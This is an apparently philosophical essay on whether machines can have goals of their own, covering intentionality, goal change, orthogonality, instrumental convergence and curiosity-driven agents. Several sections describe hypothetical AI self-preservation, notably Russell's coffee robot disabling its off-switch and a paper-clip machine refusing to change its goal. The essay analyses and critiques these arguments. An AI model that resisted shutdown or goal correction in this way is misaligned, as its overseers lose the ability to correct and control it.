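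That may be the right account of a cow's udder, but it doesn't work as well for an animal's desires. Shepherds bred collies to herd, and a collie without sheep may try to herd children or ducks. The shepherds' intentions help explain why collies have this urge, but it would be strange to say the urge belongs to the shepherds.

Popa doesn't think lacking a designer is enough to make an agent's goals its own, either. She says that only more advanced agents, such as adult humans, pursue their own goals. Nobody designed the butterfly, so an adult must have something else that the butterfly lacks. She also allows that artificial organisms might one day perform tasks completely different from those people designed them for, and we would learn more about autonomy from such organisms than from xenobots.

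### Borrowed meaning

The philosopher John Searle gave a deeper reason for doubting that a machine could have purposes of its own. Philosophers use the word *intentionality* for the way that thoughts are about things, as a desire for coffee is about coffee. Searle held that human minds have *original* (or intrinsic) intentionality, while sentences, maps and computers have only *derived* intentionality, because they are about something only if people use them that way. If he is right, a machine can't want anything on its own account, because wanting something requires a state that is about that thing.

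In his best-known argument, from 1980, Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese. The man sits in a room and follows written rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside send in questions and get back sensible answers, but the man understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

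Daniel Dennett, who rejected the distinction, used a vending machine to illustrate derived intentionality. The machine has a coin tester that enters a certain state when it accepts a US quarter. Suppose its owners move it to Panama. For years, vending machines accepted Panama's quarter-balboa as a US quarter, because American mints made both coins from the same stock. The tester now enters the same state for a quarter-balboa, and this counts as correct. Accepting a US quarter now counts as a mistake, although nothing inside the tester has changed.

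Searle and Dennett could agree that the vending machine's state means whatever its users need it to mean, but they disagreed about people. Searle thought there was always a fact about what a person is thinking, however others might use or interpret it. Dennett thought that people are much more complicated than vending machines, but that their thoughts also get their meaning from their role in some larger scheme of purposes.

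### Whether a computer can intend anything

Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers can't act. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018) sets out her reasoning and replies to it. Baker thought that an agent must be able to form intentions, and that to intend something is to think, with approval, "I shall do this", where the word "I" is essential. Oedipus demands that someone find the killer of King Laius, without realising that he is the killer himself. He has a description that fits him, but he doesn't think "I did it." Baker held that computers have only descriptive information, which they transform according to rules, and that no amount of it can produce the thought "I". She concluded that a computer can't lie, make a promise or have a will of its own.

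Berkich thinks this asks too much even of people. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger doesn't stop to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it. Berkich prefers an account from the philosopher Donald Davidson. On this account, someone acts with an intention if she favours a certain result and believes her action will bring it about, and if these attitudes cause the action in the right way.

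The last condition rules out luck. Suppose Smith wants to go to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is going to London, Ontario. A hijacker then diverts it to England. Smith's desire and belief made him board the plane, but he got where he wanted to go only by accident. On Davidson's account, Smith needs some way of representing what his own action will do, but he doesn't need to think about himself as "I".

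Berkich also thinks Baker had too narrow an idea of programming. He compares programming to cutting the notches in a plastic disk that steers a wind-up toy car. If programmers had to cut every notch, the car could only follow routes they had chosen. But a machine with sensors can cut its own notches as it meets obstacles, and a learning machine can change them according to whether it is getting closer to its target. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity mapped the ground around them, compared possible routes and chose one. Berkich counts this as intention of the crudest sort, but accepts that someone still has to show that computers can have beliefs and desires.

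Baker softened her view in later work, attributing a rudimentary first-person perspective to dogs. A dog that wants its bone and knows where it buried it digs there without needing any concept of itself. She also denied that being made by people for a purpose makes artefacts deficient.

If Berkich is right, a machine might have intentions without being conscious of itself, but this doesn't make it independent. Mission control told the rovers where to go, so the intentions they formed were about how to get there, which is what Samuel meant by subsidiary intentions.

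### Dennett's survival machine

Dennett answered Searle in 1987 with a story about a machine with much greater freedom. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a capsule that keeps your body alive until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for over four hundred years. Your children will die long before then, and you can't count on distant descendants to take an interest.

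You could put the capsule in a permanent building with a good supply of water and sunlight. This is roughly how plants live, and like a plant, the building can't move if someone decides to build a freeway through the site. So you copy animals instead, and build a giant robot with the capsule inside it.

You will be unconscious, so you can't tell the robot what to do. It has to find new sources of energy, notice danger in time to escape, and make its own plans as circumstances change. If other people have had the same idea, it may have to compete with their robots for fuel and fresh water, or decide whether an alliance is worth the risk. It will set itself further goals based on what it thinks will keep you safe, and some may take a century to achieve. Some of these goals will be mistakes, however well you design the robot. Another robot might even persuade it to stop protecting you and serve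 a different mission.

According to the doctrine of original intentionality, the robot only behaves as if it plans and decides, and its purposes are really yours. Dennett then pointed out that biologists describe us in a similar way. Richard Dawkins had called organisms "survival machines" for their genes. Genes can't see a predator or look for food, but over millions of years natural selection has favoured those that helped to build bodies that can. We are in the robot's position, and our genes are in yours, inside the capsule. If the robot's purposes are only derived because it was built to serve you, then our purposes are only derived too.

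Dennett accepted that our purposes are derived, but thought they are real all the same. The copying of genes explains why we exist, but we can ignore it and choose other things to live for. A woman who uses contraception so that she can finish a doctorate is not trying to pass on her genes, and the decision is still hers. The purpose that explains why something exists therefore need not remain its purpose, and the robot that changed its mission would be in much the same position as this woman.

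Dennett wrote in *Postscript, 1994* (1994) that he was dumbfounded by how readily philosophers dismissed this comparison. He said biologists accept the biology behind it, that bodies are products of a process that tracks, in the first instance, the "interests" of genes, and disagree only about how much this matters.

### Whether natural selection is a designer

However, genes don't want anything, and natural selection has no foresight. A person therefore can't receive a purpose from selection in the way the robot receives one from you, so hers may be original. Dennett agreed that selection is blind and represents nothing, but he thought this favored his view, because a chain of derived purposes has to begin with something that has no purpose in mind.

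This difference between people and the robot is real, but it lies in their histories. If archaeologists discovered that a vanished civilisation had bred our ancestors to be curious because it wanted clever servants, we would learn something surprising about our past. But a physicist wouldn't have to conclude from this that her curiosity had never been her own.

In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, Nanay (2006) makes a more technical objection. Dennett assumes that natural selection explains what human minds are for in the way a programmer's design explains what a computer is for. Nanay doubts this for two separate reasons.

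Biologists and philosophers disagree about what selection can explain. Elliott Sober argued that selection only eliminates individuals and doesn't explain why any one of them has the traits it has. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a useful trait and her daughter inherits it, while her brother lacks it and dies. Mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has the trait, and she would have had it even if the brother had lived. Karen Neander replied that selection can help explain an individual's traits when changes accumulate over many generations.

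Nanay says that even if Neander is right, a trait isn't derived just because something external partly explains it. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it that morning, but its colour isn't derived from his carefulness. A programmer's design is different because it is sufficient to explain what the computer is for. To say the same about selection, we would have to say that my heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts were selected for pumping blood. That requires a way of telling which earlier organs count as hearts.

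Nanay considers three ways of defining what makes an organ or limb the kind it is, and rejects each. We can't define hearts as organs that have the function of pumping blood, because function is what we were trying to explain. We can't define them by shape, because a fish's heart has one auricle and a frog's has two, and a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent isn't enough either, because an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian have a common origin but are different kinds of limb. He concludes that computers have derived intentionality in a sense in which people don't.

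Nanay's argument weakens Dennett's comparison, but it supports the third premise less than it may seem to. He says himself that it doesn't show that computers can't think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours. It also works only if the programmer's design is enough to explain what the computer is for. This is plausible for a program someone wrote line by line, but in a trained network, what a part does also depends on the data and the course of training. Nanay notes that some AI systems acquire impressive abilities without built-in routines, and he thinks this makes it increasingly promising to deny that their intentionality is derived at all.

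Another reply to Dennett is that organisms maintain themselves. This is a better reason to distinguish people from the robot, but it has nothing to do with whether their purposes came from others. A robot that maintained itself would pass the same test, whoever had built it.

### Functions that come from a history

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske thought that a thing's history does matter, but not whether that history includes a designer. On Millikan's theory, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind persisted. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals with hearts survived because of the pumping, so only pumping is the heart's function. By the same reasoning, if a drinks company in Panama chose the coin tester because it accepts quarter-balboas, detecting them is now its function, whatever its American makers intended.

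Dretske emphasised learning within a single life. Suppose a bird eats a brightly coloured caterpillar, finds it disgusting, and avoids similar caterpillars afterwards. Some state of its brain responds to the bright colour, and learning has connected that state to avoidance because of what the colour indicates. On Dretske's view, the state now has a meaning for the bird that nobody assigned to it. He told Dennett that people could in principle create an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, though not one that had it when it was created. The first years of learning by Dennett's robot might therefore give some of its states meanings that its designers never supplied.

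Critics doubted that learning could make such a sharp difference. Jerry Fodor asked when the learning period ends and the meaning becomes fixed, since nothing marks that moment. Dennett added that if trial and error in one life can create meaning, so can trial and error over the history of a species. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes other eggs out of the nest without having learned to or knowing why. Dretske accepted that on his view the cuckoo has no beliefs about what it is doing, since he doubted that any beliefs are innate.

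Training looks like a history of this kind, since a connection in a network may have its present strength because similar strengths led to better scores in the past. This resembles the explanation of why animals have hearts that pump. Popa discusses Justin Garson's broader theory of functions, under which a trait has a function if it did something that helped it persist better than an alternative in the same population. It isn't obvious that the successive settings of one network form a population, but training is closer to natural selection under this theory than under one that requires survival and reproduction.

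Popa would reply that the programmer chose what to reward, so the selection is only part of the design. But parents also choose what to praise. If a child learns to share her toys because her parents praised her for it, the lesson is no less hers under Dretske's theory. Anyone who objects that someone else set the standard needs to explain why that matters for machines and not for children.

A more serious difficulty is that something can have a function without having a purpose of its own. The heart has a function on Millikan's theory, but it doesn't pursue anything. Training could give every part of a network a function and still leave open whether the network as a whole has goals.

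### Learning what leads to what

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which trainers give a system examples and correct its answers. Systems trained either way meet Dretske's criteria for agency, because they learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But Butlin thinks only reinforcement learning produces agents, because only it is sensitive to what an output leads to later.

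Suppose a learning controller decides whether to heat a greenhouse on a cold evening. Heating loses 1 point tonight for fuel but gains 5 points tomorrow by saving seedlings. Leaving the heater off scores 0 on both days. A learner that considered only tonight's score would leave it off, because 0 is better than −1, but one whose training favours the highest total will learn to accept tonight's loss and turn it on, because −1 + 5 = 4.

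Suppose another system labels photographs of tomato leaves as healthy or mildewed. Trainers correct it one photograph at a time, and its label for one photograph doesn't affect which one it sees next. As Butlin puts it, supervised systems merely learn to give better outputs for individual inputs. A language model trained only to predict text seems to belong with the leaf labeller. If its developers then train it by reward on tasks that take many steps, it seems to move into the other group.

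Dung reports in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that Butlin later went further, arguing that some reinforcement learners act for reasons. These systems have a model of which situations follow from which actions and how valuable each situation is. Butlin argued that they therefore represent facts that count in favour of their actions and choose accordingly. Dung thinks this shows only that they control their behaviour by its expected results. He suggests that full intentional action requires beliefs and the ability to consider one's reasons as reasons, then approve or reject them.

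Dung also proposes a measure of autonomy, by which a highly autonomous system relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge and can develop new goals that its designer didn't intentionally give it. Cats meet this description because they acquire new preferences throughout their lives. An animal can begin with drives it didn't choose and still become more autonomous as it learns.

The greenhouse learner is an agent by Butlin's standard, but it still heats the greenhouse because its owner decided that healthy seedlings earn points. Butlin's work helps to show that a machine can literally have a goal, but it doesn't settle whether that goal is the machine's own.

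### Where the machine ends

Whether a goal is a system's own may also depend on the reference frame we choose. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to such a frame. They argue that this is true of every property that Barandiaran and colleagues, and also Moreno, considered essential to agency. The term "reference frame" comes from physics. A passenger asleep on a train is motionless relative to the train but moving relative to the track, so she has no definite speed until we choose one of these as the frame.

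Where we draw a system's boundary could affect whether a goal counts as its own, so we have to define the system first. In the greenhouse, if we draw the boundary around the controller, its goal of 22 °C comes from outside, because the owner sets it on the dial. If we draw it around the controller and the owner together, the goal comes from inside. We could also draw it around the circuit alone and treat the dial as part of its surroundings.

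We may also need a frame to settle whether a system has a goal at all. *Agents and Devices* (2018) starts from the idea that we can describe any physical system either as an agent that pursues goals or as a device that responds mechanically to its inputs. It then calculates how probable each description is, given a record of what the system did. The method finds the goal that best explains the behaviour, assuming that the system usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random. It also finds the best mechanical rule, which might depend only on what is in front of the system and which way it last moved. Suppose the recorded behaviour has a probability of 0.02 under the agent description and 0.005 under the device description. If we thought both descriptions equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005), or 80%.

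This probability depends on our starting assumptions and on which goals and rules we consider. It does not show where the goal came from, because the same record of behaviour would get the same probability whether an engineer, evolution or an accident had produced it.

Barandiaran and colleagues would object that a cell, unlike the greenhouse, makes its own boundary, so we don't need to draw one. This is their main disagreement with Abel and colleagues. But frame-dependence wouldn't make claims about ownership arbitrary, just as nobody can make the train stop by choosing a frame. Once we have settled on a boundary and a description, whether the goal changes when someone turns the dial is a matter of fact. Frame-dependence would also apply to people, so it gives no reason to think that only machines lack goals of their own.

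### What could make a received purpose one's own

The baker got her purpose from her parents, yet most people would call it hers. There are several possible reasons for this, and only some of them may apply to machines.

One is *control*. Her purpose guides what she does, including many decisions her parents never considered. The survival robot has this control too, and so does the greenhouse controller to a very small extent. But control isn't enough. An addict's craving may govern everything he does even though he wishes he didn't have it, and we might reasonably say he is acting from compulsion, not on a purpose of his own.

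The addict lacks *endorsement*. The baker can think about whether the bakery is worth her time and decide that it is. Dung requires something close to this for acting for reasons. Endorsement is a good test for people but hard to apply to language models, because a company can train a model to say that it endorses its values. A person's upbringing can also teach her to approve of the rest of her upbringing. Her endorsement means little unless she could reach the opposite verdict and act on it. A machine would need a similar ability, which raises the question of whether it could revise its final goals.

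*Persistence* against the maker's wishes is easier to observe. If the baker's parents tell her to sell up and she carries on, she isn't just doing what they want. The greenhouse controller stops holding 22 °C as soon as its owner turns the dial. But a controller with a jammed dial would hold 22 °C against its owner's wishes, and nobody would say that it had made the temperature its own. A person may also agree with her parents and still have her own purposes. Persistence is useful evidence that a purpose no longer depends on the giver, but we also need to know why it persists.

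Finally, she has a *stake* in the outcome. If the bakery fails, she loses her living and something she cares about. When the capsule breaks, the survival robot may lose nothing except what you saw as its reason for existing. A stake makes it much easier to understand how a purpose could matter to the one who has it. The stake needn't be survival, though, since people also give their lives for causes.

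Endorsement and a stake seem to me the most important of these, and present machines do worst on them. But none of the four depends on where a purpose came from. The third premise is therefore false if "only received" means that every purpose something has came from someone else. It is more plausible if the phrase means carrying out a purpose without endorsing it or having a stake in it. But then the second premise no longer leads to the conclusion, because it is only the claim that a machine's purposes come from people. Even if we traced every purpose in a machine to the person who put it there, we would still have to examine the machine to find out whether any had become its own.

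## Whether a machine could change or choose its final goal

If a machine could replace the purpose people gave it, knowing who gave it that purpose would do little to help us predict what it will pursue later. Several writers on advanced AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, have argued that a rational machine would never replace its purpose. Totschnig, who disagrees, calls their reasoning the *finality argument*.

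### Why a rational agent would keep its goal

Suppose a machine's final goal is to make paper clips, and an engineer offers it a new program that would make it pursue staples instead. The machine expects to make 1,000 paper clips if it keeps its goal, but only 10 paper clips and 5,000 staples if it accepts the program. Because it has to decide before the change, it can only judge these outcomes by its current goal, under which only paper clips count. It therefore compares 1,000 paper clips with 10 and refuses, even though the change would be a great success by the new goal.

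In Totschnig's shorter version of the argument, an agent could justify changing its final goal only by appeal to a higher goal, and by definition there isn't one. Both versions apply only to final goals. A machine that planned to use cheap wire will still drop the plan if the wire keeps snapping.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) reaches a less absolute conclusion: an agent has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, but other reasons can outweigh it. For example, a supplier might hand over 3,000 paper clips on condition that the machine adopts the staple goal. The change would then yield 3,010 paper clips, so the machine would have reason to accept it under its present goal. Bostrom lists several real possibilities. A machine might adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trust it enough to trade. It might delete part of a goal that takes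 up a lot of storage and almost never applies. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate.

A rational agent may change its final goal, but only when its current goal favours the change. Even then, the goal people supplied would explain why the machine has the new one.

People have drawn both fear and hope from the idea that a machine would never change its final goal. In Bostrom's best-known scenario, a superintelligent machine never gives up its goal of making paper clips and converts the whole universe into them. The hope is that a machine with the goal of serving humanity would be just as persistent.

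### Two objections that Totschnig thinks his opponents can answer

Some people change what they live for. Someone may leave a political cause after many years to devote herself to her family, so why couldn't a machine do something similar? The usual answer is that she never had a truly final goal. Evolution and upbringing left her with a disordered mix of impulses, and a different one is now strongest. Engineers can avoid this disorder by giving a machine a single objective function, which writers on this subject call a *utility function*.

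Totschnig's other preliminary objection is that reconsidering one's goals looks like a sign of intelligence. We would think a person who wanted to turn everything into office supplies was mad. Bostrom and Yudkowsky reply that a machine need not share our sense of the absurd, and that what we call obstinacy might just be consistency.

Totschnig accepts the warning against imagining AI in our own image. But human intelligence is the only general intelligence we know firsthand, so it is hard to tell which of its features are unique to humans. He thinks his opponents make the opposite mistake by imagining that future AI will be like today's machines. Segerdahl (2022), discussing the article on the Ethics Blog, wonders whether projecting the right human self-image onto future AI is a meaningful aim.

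### What a goal means

Totschnig's decisive objection is to the finality argument's assumption that what an agent wants is entirely separate from what it believes. He thinks an agent's understanding of the world determines both what its goal means and whether the goal seems valid.

Totschnig takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen. Suppose a machine built to make paper clips has used up all the paper in the world and all the people who could use the clips. The bent wires it makes may no longer count as paper clips. A machine that decides they wouldn't will stop long before then. Petersen suggested that designers might avoid the problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a size. Totschnig replies that even technical terms depend on other terms, and eventually on scientific theories. The metre, for example, is defined in terms of light, a vacuum and the second. If the theories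 turn out to be wrong, the machine will have to reinterpret its goal or give it up. We would have the same trouble with an instruction from 1750 to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists then believed burning things gave off.

Suppose the greenhouse owner sells all her tomato plants and forgets about the controller. The controller goes on holding the empty greenhouse at 22 °C, because it has only a temperature reading and a set-point. A more capable machine, with a camera and the instruction "keep the plants warm", would detect bare soil. It might turn the heater off because there is nothing to keep warm, treat the seeds in the soil as plants, or heat the greenhouse for next year's crop. Its behaviour could change in any of these ways without anyone editing the instruction.

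However, these needn't be changes of goal. If the machine turns the heater off because it sees no plants, it has only changed its beliefs about the greenhouse. If it comes to count seeds as plants, it has changed its interpretation of the goal. It has changed its final goal only if it no longer aims to keep plants warm, however it understands the words, and pursues something else, such as cataloguing moths. One way to tell is to bring the tomatoes back. If the machine turns the heater on again, it probably kept the same goal, but if it ignores the tomatoes and carries on with the moths, its goal has probably changed.

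Most of Totschnig's examples about meaning look like changes of interpretation. He expects his opponents to say that the goal stays the same in name, and answers that nobody can predict how a superhuman machine will understand the goal's wording. For practical purposes, he says, the machine would be deciding what its goal is.

This is a good reason to doubt that people could control such a machine by wording its goal carefully. But a gardener interpreting an ambiguous note from her employer is still trying to do what the employer wants. The purpose came from her employer, even if the employer didn't foresee the result. This distinction is less useful for a goal as vague as "serve humanity", where the interpretation determines nearly all of what the goal requires.

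### Whether a goal seems valid

Totschnig says that a general intelligence would understand that a goal is valid only because it furthers some value, and would therefore adopt only goals that its own values support.

Philosophers disagree about whether values are objective features of the world, products of reason, results of evolution or creations of an individual's will. Totschnig argues that on any of these views, we should expect a general AI to change its original goal once it finds values of its own. He concludes that we needn't fear a paper-clip AI, but also can't hope to keep a human-level or superhuman AI under our control.

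Suppose the machine's final goal is to keep the greenhouse at 22 °C, as the simple controller's arguably is, but it also understands why people heat greenhouses. On Totschnig's view, once the plants were gone, the machine would see that the temperature no longer served any value and stop maintaining it, as a human caretaker surely would.

The difficulty is that understanding a norm doesn't guarantee acting on it. A historian can understand what made a medieval oath binding without feeling bound by it. In the same way, a machine could know that 22 °C serves no further value, and that people want their goals to serve one, without being inclined to act on that knowledge. If it considered dropping the goal, the finality argument would apply again, because dropping it would mean fewer hours at 22 °C. Totschnig also needs the premise that any general intelligence that understands validity will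 want its goals to be valid. That may be true of thoughtful people, but he hasn't shown it for every possible intelligence, so he goes too far in calling this argument "incontrovertible".

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a reply to Totschnig from computer science, describes another gap in the finality argument. The argument assumes that the agent can tell which actions would change its goal, but no model of the world is perfect. A machine might install an update to raise its output from 1,000 paper clips to 1,200 and accidentally give itself a new goal.

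Designers might also build a machine to look for a good enough result instead of the best one. Suppose its goal is to make at least 500 paper clips, and it would make 1,000 if it kept that goal or 600 if it changed to another. Both results are enough, so its present goal gives it no reason to refuse the change.

Dennis's cases show that final goals may be less secure than the argument implies. But the machine with the faulty update hardly chose its new goal, just as a person whose tastes change after a head injury doesn't choose the new ones.

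### Why orthogonality cuts both ways

The premise that Totschnig needs conflicts with Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have a great deal of this skill even if its only final goal were to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

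Bostrom finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. But he thinks the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them. A machine might be a brilliant planner and still lack whatever else it takes to understand those truths. *The Domain of Orthogonality*, a forum post, replies that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the possible combinations of intelligence and final goals. That depends on how well a mind can plan without understanding such truths, and nobody has a good way to find out.

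Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, thinks the thesis is literally false, so he defends a narrower version. An agent whose main goal is to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't get much done. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use.

For the remaining goals, he notes that some designs keep the utility function separate from the planning, so an engineer could swap in another one. For other designs, he imagines an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that answers questions accurately. A less intelligent machine with any goal could ask the oracle what each of its actions would lead to, then choose the best. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who thinks high intelligence always brings certain goals would have to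 explain why this arrangement couldn't work.

If Bostrom and Armstrong are right, people could give a machine any purpose they managed to specify, including human welfare, and it wouldn't outgrow that purpose just by becoming more intelligent. This supports the argument for dependence. But their thesis also allows for machines with goals that no person has had or wanted. Bostrom thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one with human values. Armstrong warns designers that they can't rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

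The orthogonality thesis also doesn't imply that goals are permanent. Armstrong says he is considering only which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, not how an agent might move between them. A machine could switch from pursuing paper clips to pursuing staples, and remain equally intelligent, without contradicting the thesis.

### Fetching the coffee

A machine may resist people even if it keeps the goal they gave it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that any efficient goal-directed system will tend to improve itself, protect its goal, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, even if nobody programs it to. Bostrom developed this idea into *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share certain instrumental goals.

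The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable its off-switch.

According to *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Russell argued about this online with other AI researchers around 2019. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he described the robot's task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent making choices whose results are partly random. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

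Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee, and there is a 1% chance that the human will switch it off first. Its expected reward is 0.99 if it does nothing about this, and 1 if it presses a button that prevents the human from switching it off. Pressing the button is therefore the best solution, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or any dislike of people.

This result would change if pressing the button lowered the robot's utility by 0.02, perhaps because the delay would let the coffee go cold. The robot would then do better not to press it. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, answered that the robot would no longer have a reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee, according to Parlons Futur, a French site that reproduces the exchange. He is right about a robot that delivers a single cup, but one whose job was to keep an office supplied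 with coffee would never reach that point.

Designers can also give the robot the goal of satisfying a person when it is uncertain what she wants, as in a model by Russell and his team that the Future of Life Institute describes. Suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot instead announces the plan and lets her switch it off when the plan is bad, a bad plan is worth 0 rather than −10, and the expected value rises to 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch working, provided that she can recognise a bad plan.

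### Bruiger's missing step

Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, objects that Russell's reasoning leaves out a step. A machine can't fetch coffee while it is switched off, but it doesn't follow that it will try to stay on. Bruiger says it would also need an instruction to optimise, meaning to let nothing obstruct its goal. He thinks survival is the only final goal of a true agent, such as an organism, and that a machine that doesn't produce and maintain itself has no life to protect and no concept of its own existence. He therefore holds that Deep Blue could not have tried to preserve itself in order to win at chess unless someone had told it to.

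Bruiger is right that having a goal isn't enough. The greenhouse controller has one, and does nothing to stop its owner from unplugging it. Unlike the controller, Russell's robot searches for the plan with the highest expected reward. Its model of the world includes the off-switch, and it can take an action that affects whether anyone uses the switch. Deep Blue also searched for good moves, but it considered only chess positions, so it could not take unplugging into account.

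But the robot doesn't need a life of its own to avoid being switched off. It only has to predict that it won't get the coffee if it is switched off, just as it might predict that it won't if a door is locked. Its designers have to make it optimise, as they routinely do when they train machines by reward, but they don't have to tell it to protect itself. Bruiger's objection therefore limits the argument to machines that optimise, which needn't be alive. He also leaves open whether systems that program themselves might start to optimise without being told to.

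Other critics doubt that even machines that optimise would necessarily protect themselves. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an action that helps with one of an agent's goals may not help with its goals as a whole. If the robot values coffee at 1 and obeying a request to stop at 5, resisting the request would gain it 1 but lose it 5.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the related claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he thinks the claim may not help us predict much, because we can't always say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. He thinks it predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental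 convergence is strong enough to support the fear that AI will seek power and disempower humanity.

Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models behave like Russell's robot. Even if they do, Samuel could still call their self-protection a subsidiary intention, because the robot protects itself in order to fetch the coffee.

### A machine with nothing to do

In *The content intelligence*, Holl (2024) goes further than Bruiger and argues that a truly general AI would do nothing. According to Holl, people act because instincts for survival and reproduction give them needs that motivate them. An AI has neither instinct. If people assign it a goal, it will act, but only as an intelligent tool. Holl concludes that AI systems without human-defined goals would not inherently threaten humanity's existence. A threat would probably require something closer to artificial life, with other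 functions of a mind added to intelligence.

A system with no goals of any kind would presumably do nothing, but people build machines to do things, so this has little bearing on the machines we are likely to have. In Bostrom's scenario, the paper-clip machine is dangerous because of a goal that people gave it, and calling it a tool wouldn't make it less dangerous. Holl sets instrumental goals aside in a footnote, assuming that AI will have no primary goal for them to serve. This doesn't answer Russell, whose robot does have a primary goal.

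Holl also sees the conclusion as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. But an intelligence without a goal would not show that there is a goal no intelligence could have, and Holl admits that such a system may fall outside the thesis.

### Rewarding curiosity

Holl assumes that a machine without instincts will act only if someone assigns it a task. But researchers have built machines that explore without an assigned task. These machines predict what they will observe after each action, and the larger the error in the prediction, the larger the reward they receive.

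For example, a robot opens a door and predicts that the next room will be at 20 °C, but it is at 26 °C. If the reward is the square of the error, the robot gets a reward of 36. After a few visits it predicts 25 °C and gets only 1, so it has more to gain by trying another door.

Deepak Pathak and colleagues used a reward of this kind in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). Without any reward from the game, their program learned to get through about 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

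This method has a well-known weakness, the noisy-television problem. Suppose a screen shows either 0 or 10 at random. The best prediction on average is 5, which is always wrong by 5, so the robot receives a reward of 25 every time it looks. As the robot learns to predict everything else in the building, it ends up staring at the screen.

Pathak and colleagues tried to avoid such distractions by having their program predict only things relevant to its own actions. It would then get no reward for watching leaves blow in the wind. But in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the program change the channel. The program's actions now affected the picture, and the television made it much slower to learn to reach the end of the maze.

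Another solution, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s, is to reward *learning progress*, meaning the improvement in the machine's predictions. The robot then gets no reward from the screen, because the squared error stays at 25. It gets a reward of 36 − 1 = 35 from the room while it is learning about it, and nothing afterwards.

Runpeng Dai and colleagues applied curiosity to language models in *CDE* (2025). Their models practised mathematics problems and earned bonuses for exploring. One bonus depended on how improbable the model considered its own answer, and another on how much its estimates of future reward disagreed. The bonuses raised scores on competition mathematics problems by about 3 points compared with standard training. Curiosity here was a means to the ordinary goal of getting the right answer.

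A curious robot chooses which door to open, and what it explores changes as it learns, but people decide whether to reward it for surprise or for learning progress. The robot in front of the television, like Wiener's bottle factory, pursues a goal that people gave it, with results they did not foresee.

### Machines that set themselves goals

*Autotelic* agents, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", set goals for themselves and learn to achieve them. Cédric Colas and colleagues surveyed them in 2022. An autotelic agent must represent possible goals, choose between them and check whether it has achieved the one it chose. It practises that goal, and the check provides the reward.

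Many of these agents choose goals by learning progress, which is how fast they are improving at each goal. Suppose a robot arm's success rate stayed at 95% for pushing a cube and 0% for lifting a table, but rose from 20% to 35% for stacking two cubes. The arm would practise stacking, because pushing the cube is too easy to teach it much and lifting the table is too hard.

In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020), Colas and colleagues built an agent that could make up goals no one had described to it. A simulated partner described in simple sentences what the agent had just done, and the agent recombined the words into new goals. After learning to make animals grow by bringing them food or water, it could set itself the goal of growing a plant. At first it tried food as well as water, but with practice it learned that plants needed water.

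An agent with thousands of possible goals can't try each one often enough to measure its progress. In *MAGELLAN* (2025), by Loris Gaven and colleagues, an agent based on a language model learns to predict its own progress from what it knows about similar goals. In their experiments, only this method let the agent master all of a large and changing set of goals. Programs that propose their own training exercises, including Cowsik and colleagues' two networks from 2026, work in a related way.

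In all these systems, people still build the environment, decide what kinds of goals the agent can represent, and write the rule for choosing between them. They also supply either the check for success or the examples from which the agent learns to check for itself. The agent that tried to grow a plant got its vocabulary from a partner that researchers had programmed. An agent that asks a language model to suggest interesting goals relies on what people have written about their interests.

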